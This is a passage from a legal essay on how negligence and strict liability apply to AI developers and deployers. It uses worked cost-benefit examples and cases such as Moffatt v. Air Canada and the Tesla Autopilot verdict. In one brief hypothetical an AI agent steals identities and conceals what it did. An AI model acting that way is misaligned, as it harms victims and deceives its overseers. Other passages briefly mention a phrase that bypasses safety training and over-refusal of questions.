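Forecasts go out of date too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 under the earlier estimate and 2.4 under the later one. A careful developer could have misjudged the speed, but even the earlier estimate made it unreasonable to assume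 that April results would still hold in October.

Official warnings make it easier for a court to fix the date by which a developer knew that AI capabilities had changed. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A developer would find it hard to argue that it learned of the change after that.

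### From reasonable in April to negligent in October

Suppose a company sells access to a model that security firms use to test their own networks. Anyone with a credit card can buy access. The company does not check buyers' identities, and this untaken precaution would remove four-fifths of the risk that a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital. The break-in would cost $50 million.

The company reviews its safeguards on 1 April and 1 October. Between reviews it keeps improving the model, so the chance of a break-in doubles every three months. Better software halves the cost of the check over the same period. All these figures are invented, and the table gives them as six-month rates.

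| Date | Chance of the break-in | Expected harm the check would prevent | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 0.5% | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1 July | 1% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 August | 1.26% | $504,000 | $476,000 |
| 1 October | 2% | $800,000 | $300,000 |

The company was right to leave out the check in April, but by October the same omission is negligent under Hand's formula because the check's price has fallen and the risk has risen. Neither change would have been enough alone. The check would have cost $400,000 more than the harm it was expected to prevent if only the risk had risen, and $100,000 more if only the price had fallen.

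The check becomes worth its cost around the start of August, two months before the next review. If a criminal attacks the hospital in September, the company will say that it had not yet reconsidered the check. Whether this excuses the company depends on how much an earlier review would have cost. Over August and September, the check would have prevented about $213,000 of expected harm for about $127,000. An August review that led the company to install the check would therefore have been worth up to $86,000. A company that had just improved its model would struggle to explain why it waited for the next scheduled review.

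Recent evidence suggests that both changes are happening, although nobody has measured them this neatly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports NCSC's view that AI lets people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Someone still has to install those fixes, so the burden on a hospital's own staff may have grown. When NCSC issued its warning on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. On 24 November, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A court judging a decision made on 10 November should not assume that the company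 knew about this rise, unless the company's own records had already shown it.

Software companies already face such deadlines. In March 2017 the volunteers behind Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw and published a fix. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a policy of installing such fixes within 48 hours, but it missed one of its systems. In May attackers got in through the flaw, and they took the personal data of about 147 million people. Nobody could have expected Equifax to install the fix before it existed, but by May it had been free to download for two months. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia let customers' negligence claims proceed, and the company settled before any jury decided whether it had been careless.

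### Duties after a sale

Carmakers had to deal with defects discovered after sale long before software companies did. *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959) arose after GM learned that the power brakes on its 1953 Buicks could suddenly fail. GM told dealers to repair any affected car that came in but did not warn the owners. One owner took his car to a dealer after its brakes failed, and a mechanic who forgot about the brakes drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. Michigan's highest court held that a manufacturer must warn promptly if it learns of a hidden, life-threatening defect shortly after the product goes on the market.

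An English judge reached a similar result in *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), after a wheel came off an Austin Allegro. The manufacturer had told its dealers that wheels were coming loose but had not told owners. The judge thought it should have admitted the problem publicly and recalled the cars.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) contains a more general rule, which many American courts follow in some form. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who need the warning and probably don't know of the danger, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. It also depends on whether the risk is large enough to justify the burden of warning.

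The Restatement's duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is liable only if it fails to carry out a recall required by a statute or government order, or if it carelessly carries out a recall it began voluntarily. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), the Michigan Supreme Court likewise held that the manufacturer of an old metal-bending machine had no duty to recall it or fit it with newer safety equipment. A duty to disclose a hidden defect is therefore easier to establish than a duty to keep improving a product that was acceptable when it was sold.

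That distinction is hard to apply to AI. Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase bypasses a model's safety training. The weakness was in the model from the start, so the case resembles *Comstock*. If researchers invent a filter that halves the rate of ordinary errors, the case is closer to *Gregory*. But if they discover the phrase and publish a filter that blocks it on the same day, the claimant will argue that the model had a hidden defect, and the developer will argue that the filter is a new invention.

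The EU's new product liability directive avoids some of this argument by holding manufacturers responsible for failing to supply safety updates when they are able to, though it does not order anyone to issue updates. Its preamble adds that a manufacturer is not responsible if it supplies the update and the owner fails to install it.

### Hosted models and released weights

The American rules on recall assume that the seller has parted with the product, but a developer that hosts a model on its own servers keeps it and supplies it again every time somebody sends a question. A court can therefore apply ordinary negligence to the developer's decision to keep supplying it. The developer also easily meets the conditions for a warning, because it knows its account holders and can show them a message when they log in. If a warning isn't enough, it can block a type of request the same day.

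A developer that has published a model's weights can post a warning and a corrected version, but it may not know who has downloaded the old version, and a criminal who wants the dangerous abilities will ignore the correction. The developer's last effective chance to take care was before publication, so it had to consider all the harm it could foresee over the life of the copies.

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of contributing to the $50 million break-in during its first six months. The model stays the same, but criminals build better tools around it, so the chance doubles in each of the next three half-years. The expected loss is $250,000 in the first six months and $3.75 million over two years. Removing hacking material from the training data would cost $1 million and halve the risk. If the developer hosts the model, this reduces the expected loss by only $125,000 in the first six months,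 and the developer can reasonably wait because it can add a filter later. If the developer intends to publish the weights, removing the material reduces the expected loss by $1.875 million and is worth its cost, but only if the developer does it before publication.

However, precautions built into published weights may not last. In October 2026 AISI reported on the method of leaving dangerous biological data out of the training of protein models. The method was effective, but further training could undo it. A developer that claims credit for such a measure should therefore count only the protection likely to survive an attempt to remove it.

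Open-weight models also affect how much harm a hosted model can prevent by refusing requests. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Open-weight models also cost far less to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The developer of a hosted model could argue that a criminal whose request its model refused would have used an open-weight model instead.

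This argument becomes stronger as a model gets older. It fails if no open model could have done the job at the time of the attack, but if several could, an identity check on the hosted model might have prevented very little. Delaying criminals by a few months can still be valuable, because hospitals can use the time to repair their systems. Developers also can't assume that the gap between open and hosted models will stay the same. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps in ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

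### Judging with knowledge of the outcome

Even if the law sets the right date for judging a precaution, jurors may find it hard to ignore what happened afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this on 76 Stanford undergraduates with a story about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge. Ice and debris might collect under it in winter and cause a flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator to watch the river and raise the bridge.

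The participants listened to a recording of about thirty minutes, with slides. One group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. Another heard a trial, in which the city had not hired anyone, a barge and blocks of ice had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner sued. The same actors gave parallel evidence in both versions. Each participant had to decide whether the chance of a flood, judged before the winter, met the 10% threshold at which Hand's formula required the operator.

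According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the committee group wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of the people who heard a trial thought the city should have done so. The trial participants also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. The 56.9% figure includes a third group, whose judge warned them about hindsight and told them to consider how else the winter might have gone, but the warning made no significant difference.

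The experiment used a small group of students listening to a tape, so it can't show how often real juries make this mistake. It does isolate the effect well, because the evidence was almost the same in every group. If the effect carries over to AI, a developer could still lose a trial over a choice that most sensible people would have supported in April.

The usual advice to such a developer is to keep dated records of its decisions. A good record would identify the model version, the precaution the developer considered, the test results it relied on and its estimates of risk and cost. Without one, witnesses who already know the outcome have to reconstruct what they believed years earlier.

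But the students at the trial had good evidence of what the city knew, and most of them still found it negligent. A dated record helps to prove what a company knew, but it may not stop jurors from thinking that the danger was obvious. Evidence from an outsider who reviewed the decision before the accident might help more, because that person, like the committee group, judged it without knowing the outcome. If independent testers had agreed in April that the identity check was unnecessary, the company could show that people with no profits at stake had reached the same conclusion before the attack. Kamin and Rachlinski did not test whether this would persuade anyone.

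A developer should also record what would make it reconsider its decision. The company in the example could have written in April that it would reconsider the identity check if its model completed a hardened cyber range or if the price fell below $500,000. That entry would help to show that the company took the risk seriously. But if the model completed the range in July and the company did nothing, the entry would be strong evidence for the claimant.

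### Whether anyone can follow a moving standard

A developer could fairly object that it can't obey a standard that changes every month. A jury might decide in 2030 that the developer should have installed a safeguard in the second week of August 2026, even though nobody could have told it so at the time. A fixed rule, even a strict one, would at least let the developer plan.

The legal standard stays the same as capabilities change. Hand's formula compares the same quantities in April and October, just as a driver owes reasonable care both before and after the road freezes. Developers cause many of the changes themselves, by training a stronger model or giving an old one new tools, so they often have the first chance to notice them.

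Fixed rules can also become outdated within months. Suppose a regulator had required every new model to take the Last Ones test from April 2026. AISI wrote that same month that ranges without defences would no longer be hard enough to distinguish between the most capable models. By December the test would have revealed little about the danger to a hardened network. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because its flexibility suits models whose abilities and uses keep changing.

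Reasonable care also allows reasonable time to react. A court should not expect a developer to redesign its safeguards immediately after AISI publishes a result, but it can expect the developer to read the result promptly and consider a simple temporary measure, such as suspending a tool, while its engineers work on a better one.

This doesn't fully answer the objection in close cases. On 1 August the identity check costs $476,000 and prevents $504,000 of expected harm, and no company can estimate either figure to within 6%. A jury that blamed the company for waiting until the middle of August would be holding it to a calculation it could not have made. By October the check prevents $500,000 more in expected harm than it costs, so the company can't blame the delay on uncertainty about the figures.

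## Judging the business that deploys someone else's model

A developer may be the first to learn that its model has become more dangerous, but it usually knows little about the hospital or accounting firm that uses the model. It doesn't know which patients the hospital treats or how tired the night staff are. A court therefore has to judge the deployer's care separately, and it may find that both the developer and the deployer took too little care.

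### Precautions only the deployer can take

Suppose a hospital buys a model to sort referral letters from family doctors. It could use the model to decide which letters a nurse reads first or which patients wait six months for an appointment. A mistake in the reading order may cause a delay of a few hours, but a patient wrongly made to wait six months may die.

A deployer also decides what the model can do without permission. An accounting firm can let an AI agent prepare payments but not send them, or send only payments under $500 to suppliers the firm has paid before. The developer can build such controls, but only the firm knows what its ordinary invoices look like. These limits help even against failures nobody has predicted, because the agent can't send a large payment whatever goes wrong inside it.

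Before using the model, the hospital can test it on old letters whose outcomes it already knows. Once the model is in use, a nurse can check the results, and the hospital can tell patients that software sorted their letters and how to ask for a second look. The hospital can also switch the model off if something goes wrong, but this is realistic only if its old way of sorting letters still works.

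### When a hospital owes human review

Suppose the model marks 45,000 letters a year as routine and is wrong about one in every 1,000 of them. One mistake in fifteen delays treatment long enough to cause a serious injury, and each injury costs $500,000. A nurse can read a letter for $5 and would catch 60% of the mistakes. All these figures are invented. The benefit of reading one letter is

chance of a mistake × 1/15 × 60% × $500,000

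or $20,000 times the chance of a mistake. Reading a letter is therefore worth $5 if the chance that the model got it wrong is above one in 4,000.

| Situation | Mistakes a year in the letters nurses read | Mistakes caught | Expected harm prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive nurses read every routine letter | 45 | 27 | $900,000 | $225,000 |
| Nurses read every letter but mostly trust the model | 45 | 4.5 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
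| Improved model, attentive nurses read every letter | 4.5 | 2.7 | $90,000 | $225,000 |
| Improved model, attentive nurses read the riskiest tenth | 2.25 | 1.35 | $45,000 | $22,500 |

Under Hand's formula, the hospital must at first review all the letters. Once the model improves and is wrong about only one routine letter in 10,000, reading them all costs more than it saves. But if a tenth of the letters contain half the mistakes, as the last row assumes, the hospital must still have nurses read that tenth, which might be the letters that describe several symptoms at once.

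The problem in the second row is common, because people who check a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop looking closely. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators around the world have instinctively turned to human oversight to control AI. But a tired nurse who approves everything removes little risk. The hospital can't defend itself by saying that its checks were useless, because the claimant can name a better check, such as mixing letters with known mistakes into the pile and retraining the nurses who miss them.

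The hospital also has to find out its error rate. If the rate is one in 1,000, a test on 3,000 old letters has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and at $5 a letter it costs $15,000. Finding no mistakes would not justify dropping the full review, because ruling out a rate of one in 4,000 with the same confidence takes 12,000 letters and costs $60,000. Even the larger test costs much less than the full review, which costs $225,000 every year.

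The hospital can't skip a worthwhile review just because the model makes fewer mistakes than the nurses who used to sort the letters by themselves.

### Errors that users can't recognise

The calculation assumes that a nurse can recognise a mistake. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that users of many AI tools can't. Some tools copy a human ability such as sight, and anyone watching can tell when a car's camera mistakes a bus for open road. Other tools are built to find patterns that people miss. If one of them recommends an unusual treatment, the doctor has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the advice, because the tool is meant to find what she doesn't know. She may not learn afterwards whether the advice was right either, since nobody knows how the patient would have done on another treatment.

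Selbst thinks this is a serious problem for negligence law. If it was reasonable to adopt the tool, a court that blamed the doctor for missing an error no human could have detected would be imposing strict liability. The tool may reduce the total number of injuries, but the people it injures will recover no damages.

Selbst accepts that users can learn to recognise some errors. One model, trained on hospital records, rated asthma patients as less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, probably because those patients sought help early and received emergency treatment, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. The researchers had built the model so that people could read its reasoning, and any doctor could see that this rule made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known what to think. Selbst also cites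 a study of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which staff at Duke's hospitals gradually developed a feel for working with it. He writes that if users catalogue a tool's errors, what they learn can become part of reasonable care.

Published failure rates suggest that this has already happened for some tools. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis model that the software company Epic had sold to hundreds of American hospitals, and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. A doctor still couldn't tell which patients it had missed, but after that study no hospital could reasonably treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe.

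Language models, which became common only after Selbst wrote, often make errors of a kind that people can check. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that legal research tools from two leading publishers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of their test questions. A lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists. Checking costs time, but that is a matter for Hand's formula and not a limit on what the lawyer could have known. (Neither study shows how often today's versions fail. A court would need the failure rate of the version the deployer used, on the task it used it for.)

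A deployer can also be careless without predicting the particular error, just as the defendant in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* was liable for an explosion it couldn't have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, makes a similar argument about AI agents, though mainly about their developers. The hospital can foresee that some urgent letters will end up in the routine pile, so its own decision to use the model without checks can be the breach, even if no individual nurse did anything wrong.

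Selbst's argument still holds for the errors that remain after the deployer has taken every precaution worth its cost. With the improved model, nurses leave nine-tenths of the routine letters unread, and those letters contain 2.25 mistakes a year. About one patient every seven years will suffer a serious injury as a result and have no negligence claim against the hospital. This problem will probably grow as models improve, because the remaining errors will be rarer and harder for a human reviewer to recognise.

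### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule.

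In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, so the link to the correct page did not excuse the airline.

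The decision is a weak precedent. It binds no other court, an employee argued the airline's case, and the airline offered no evidence of how the chatbot worked. The tribunal didn't identify a precaution the airline had failed to take. It inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer, much as a jury could under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. A better-prepared deployer would have shown what tests it ran. But a cheap precaution is easy to think of, such as asking the chatbot the most common questions about fares and comparing its answers with the written policy.

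The case also shows how a deployer can be liable for purely financial loss when the developer is not. Moffatt lost only money, and negligence law usually gives no claim for that, but the tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. English law and many American states recognise similar claims in some business relationships, so a consumer misled by a shop's AI sales agent may have a claim against the shop even without one against the developer.

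A California statute, AB 316, now rules out an argument like Air Canada's. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable to argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't make deployers strictly liable. They can still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The hospital could therefore still raise Selbst's point that no reasonable nurse would have noticed the error, but it couldn't defend itself by saying that the model made the decision instead of the hospital.

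### The Tesla driver

The crash behind the verdict of more than $240 million against Tesla happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. As he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was a private driver, but his position was much like a deployer's because he was using someone else's system among members of the public.

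In August 2025 the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). He had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant. The jury put the compensation for both victims at $129 million. Under Florida law Tesla had to pay only its own share:

33% × $129 million = $42.57 million

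Punitive damages of $200 million brought the total to $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and three other trade groups filed a brief supporting the company.

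Their brief lists the safety features that the claimants said were missing: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The trade groups reply that these features were not customary in 2019, and that a car which brakes for such hazards will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it.

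The point about custom is weak, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 that used a camera to watch the driver and offered hands-free driving only on mapped highways. The groups' argument about causation is better. The driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features, and the groups say no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

If the verdict is upheld, it will support holding a developer responsible for failing to guard against a foreseeably careless user. It doesn't excuse the user, and in most states a driver who was 67% to blame for his own injuries would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

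### How courts divide the fault

A developer may argue that the deployer's carelessness was a superseding cause, a later event so unexpected or independent that it ends the developer's responsibility. This rarely works if the missing precaution was supposed to guard against that kind of event. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into roadworks, splashing a worker with boiling enamel. New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable for not putting up a proper barrier, because drivers foreseeably leave the road, whatever the reason. Similarly, a developer that designs a confusing screen can't escape liability by blaming a tired nurse, because nurses can be expected to get tired. The developer has a better argument if it clearly told the hospital not to use the model for children and the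 hospital did anyway.

If the hospital and the developer are both at fault, American juries usually give each a percentage, but states differ on how much the patient can collect from each. Suppose a delayed referral causes a $500,000 injury, and the jury finds the hospital 60% responsible and the developer 40%. In some states the patient has to collect $300,000 from the hospital and $200,000 from the developer. In others, as in England, the patient can collect the full amount from either one, which then has to recover the other's share. This protects the patient if one of them can't pay.

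The companies' contract may change the final split. One company can promise to cover the other's liability (an indemnity), or a developer can cap what it will pay a customer. If the cap is $50,000 and the patient collects the full $500,000 from the hospital, the hospital may recover only $50,000 of the developer's $200,000 share. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract, but it weakens the developer's incentive to take care. Tschider argues that such terms distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause.

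A developer can also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component maker is liable if the component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a metalworking firm had made a tank to a coffee factory's specifications, and a worker was burned because the finished system lacked safety devices. New Jersey's highest court held that the firm was not liable. If courts treat models as products, this defence would probably fail for the developer of a model that invents doses. It might succeed if the model worked properly but a medical app's designer had removed the step that checked each dose against the patient's weight.

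Agents make all this harder, because the user may not have chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have foreseen it. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing such cases by how the user and the agent interacted. If the agent was only a tool, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. Yao would treat cases where the two planned the task together, or where the agent drifted off course by itself, as separate categories. A court could also ask which party could easily have taken a precaution. An accounting firm that gave its agent unlimited power to make payments would be careless whether or not the agent drifted.

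Under the EU's new product liability directive, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A hospital that retrained a general chatbot on its own records and offered it to patients as a diagnostic tool might well count as a manufacturer, but one that only changed settings the developer had provided for deployers to adjust should not.

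The hospital could no longer defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, and a patient could claim the full loss from it even if the developer was also liable. But it would escape liability if it proved that the defect lay in a part of the product its changes had not affected.

### Colorado's duty of care

In 2024 Colorado passed an act that would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to use reasonable care. The duty was narrower than in ordinary negligence, because it covered only discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. A company that followed the act's rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. For deployers, those rules included having a risk-management programme and carrying out impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the act.

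The duty never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Government Technology. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint in April 2026. Under an agreed order three days later, xAI would hold off seeking an injunction until the state had settled its rules (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that repealed the 2024 act and dropped the duty of care for both groups (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

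The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure. A developer must tell deployers about its system's intended uses, known limitations and material updates. A person who loses a job or a loan because of an automated decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. The act exempts most uses of AI in health care and gives individuals no new right to sue. But a claimant's expert in a negligence case could still use the act's definition of meaningful review to explain what was wrong with nurses who approved everything.

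For claims under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the act also requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, but either can buy insurance. The ban on such contracts doesn't protect a deployer that used the system in a way the developer never intended, if the developer made the required disclosures. These rules don't apply to a patient's ordinary negligence claim.

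### Relying on the developer's assurances

A deployer can't repeat all of a developer's tests, and negligence law doesn't require it to. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a fragment of a metal tool flew into an English worker's eye. His employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and no reasonable inspection would have revealed that the steel was too hard. The House of Lords held that the employer had not been negligent. (Parliament later made employers liable for injuries from equipment that was defective through someone else's carelessness.) But in *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a worker lost the sight of an eye to a chisel that had already splintered and hurt a colleague. His employer was liable because it knew about the first accident and had not withdrawn the chisel.

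A hospital may likewise trust a developer's figures until it has reason to doubt them. Epic had reported that its sepsis model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. The Michigan researchers found 63%, where chance would give 50%. A hospital that bought the model before their study could say it had relied on a reputable supplier, though a court might ask why it hadn't tested the model on its own patients. A hospital that kept using the model in the same way after the study would be closer to the employer in *Taylor*.

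The assurance also has to cover the deployer's own use of the model. A claim that a model answers medical exam questions accurately is weak evidence that it sorts a hospital's referral letters well. If the developer has tested it on referral letters from similar hospitals, and an outside group has confirmed the result, the hospital has much better grounds for trusting the model. That result may not hold for the next version, so the hospital should ask the developer to announce updates and run a smaller test of its own after each one.

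How much checking a court expects will depend on the deployer's resources and on what could go wrong. A two-person accounting firm can't test an agent on thousands of old invoices, and it would be unreasonable to require that. But the firm can read the developer's list of known limitations and keep the agent from sending large payments without approval. If the developer's contract says a person must check every payment, the firm can't later claim it relied on a salesman who said otherwise.

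## When careful release still leaves a catastrophic risk

An accounting firm that can't make an AI agent safe enough can decide not to use it. A developer can likewise decide not to release a model, or not to train it. In Ramakrishnan's example of the three safety regimes, even the comprehensive one leaves a one in a thousand chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, an expected harm of $200 million. If the release would benefit the developer and the public by only $150 million in total, its expected harm exceeds its benefit, however careful the developer has been.

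Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from their activity level, which is how much they do it, if at all. Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference with a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. Every extra mile endangers pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury decide whether the view was worth the risk. Under negligence, the driver pays for an accident only if he drove badly. Under strict liability, he would pay for anyone he hit, so he would take the longer route only if he valued the view more than the added risk.

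If a court looks only at care, the developer with the comprehensive regime owes nothing, and it has no reason to hold the model back. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $200 million and earn at most $150 million, so it would cancel the release. (This assumes that it could pay the damages, which is doubtful for a catastrophe.)

### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this gap makes negligence the wrong rule for advanced AI. A claimant has to name a precaution the defendant failed to take, and according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, not building or deploying the system doesn't count as one under current law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares this to how courts treat an SUV driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was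 worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model when nobody knew how to control it.

The problem is worst for behaviour that nobody can foresee. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that some failures come from behaviours that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court can't name any precaution the developer should have taken. The victim then bears the loss. Weil would make the developer pay without proof of fault. He argues that this would also give it a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence only pushes it to adopt the established ones. (*Borel*, the asbestos case, suggests that he understates negligence here, since the court required manufacturers to do research.)

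Weil also helped to design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

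### Whether a release can be careless

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread negligence law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure to take care, and he finds this a more natural description than "too much activity". Lord Reid said similarly in *Bolton v Stone* that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. A Pennsylvania court applied the same idea to a drug in *Lance v. Wyeth*. Because society accepts the risks of driving, judges don't treat an ordinary car journey as negligent in itself, but society has not accepted the release of models that may do serious harm for reasons nobody understands. Judges also tell jurors only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, so jurors never hear the economists' distinction between too little care and too much activity.

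Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented that behaviour. In the Raine case, for instance, OpenAI instead says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and built in safeguards. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it couldn't reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

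He is right that a court can find a release negligent, but it is less clear how often courts will. The early suits concern chatbots that encouraged suicide or delusions, and juries are easily persuaded in such cases. *Lance* requires that a drug be too harmful for anyone to use, a test that is hard to meet for a general-purpose model, which is useful to nearly all of its users. The *Restatement (Third)* also lets a judge rule that a company had no duty when the claimant objects only to its having made the product. A judge who thinks Congress should decide whether a technology goes ahead could end the case on that ground.

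If non-release is the untaken precaution, causation is easy to prove, because the public could not have misused an unreleased model. But the burden of that precaution includes the loss of all the benefits the release would have brought. A claimant may do better to argue that the developer should have delayed or restricted the release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of its possible cyber abilities. In September, OpenAI planned a broad release that would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both decisions help show that such measures are practicable.

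### Outside benefits and subsidies

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it discourages companies from creating benefits for other people. This objection applies to the decision to release a model as well as to a chatbot's answers about doses. Suppose the release would earn the developer $150 million and give other people $300 million of benefit that they don't pay for. Society would gain $250 million after the $200 million of expected harm is subtracted, but under strict liability the developer would cancel the release because it would expect to lose $50 million.

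In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares the misuse of AI to the misuse of electricity. A power company may have to pay when its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer misuses the electricity. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI developers, because a power company can't see what its customers do with the current, whereas a developer that hosts a model can monitor its use and refuse a request.

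In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that the government should pay for public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than give developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers. The legal economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, also thinks strict liability combined with subsidies is right in principle. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million would be enough for the release to go ahead. Weil adds that if a developer can cut the risk without losing much of the benefit, strict liability mostly pushes it to do so.

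Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop the developer from making its model refuse too many questions, such as those about doses. The subsidy is more convincing for the decision to release, because the government could make one payment for one release if it could estimate the outside benefit, but it can't price millions of replies. This favours confining strict liability to catastrophes, which wouldn't affect most everyday answers, though it would affect those about biology or computer security. That still leaves a problem for judges, who can impose strict liability but can't grant the subsidy.

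### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

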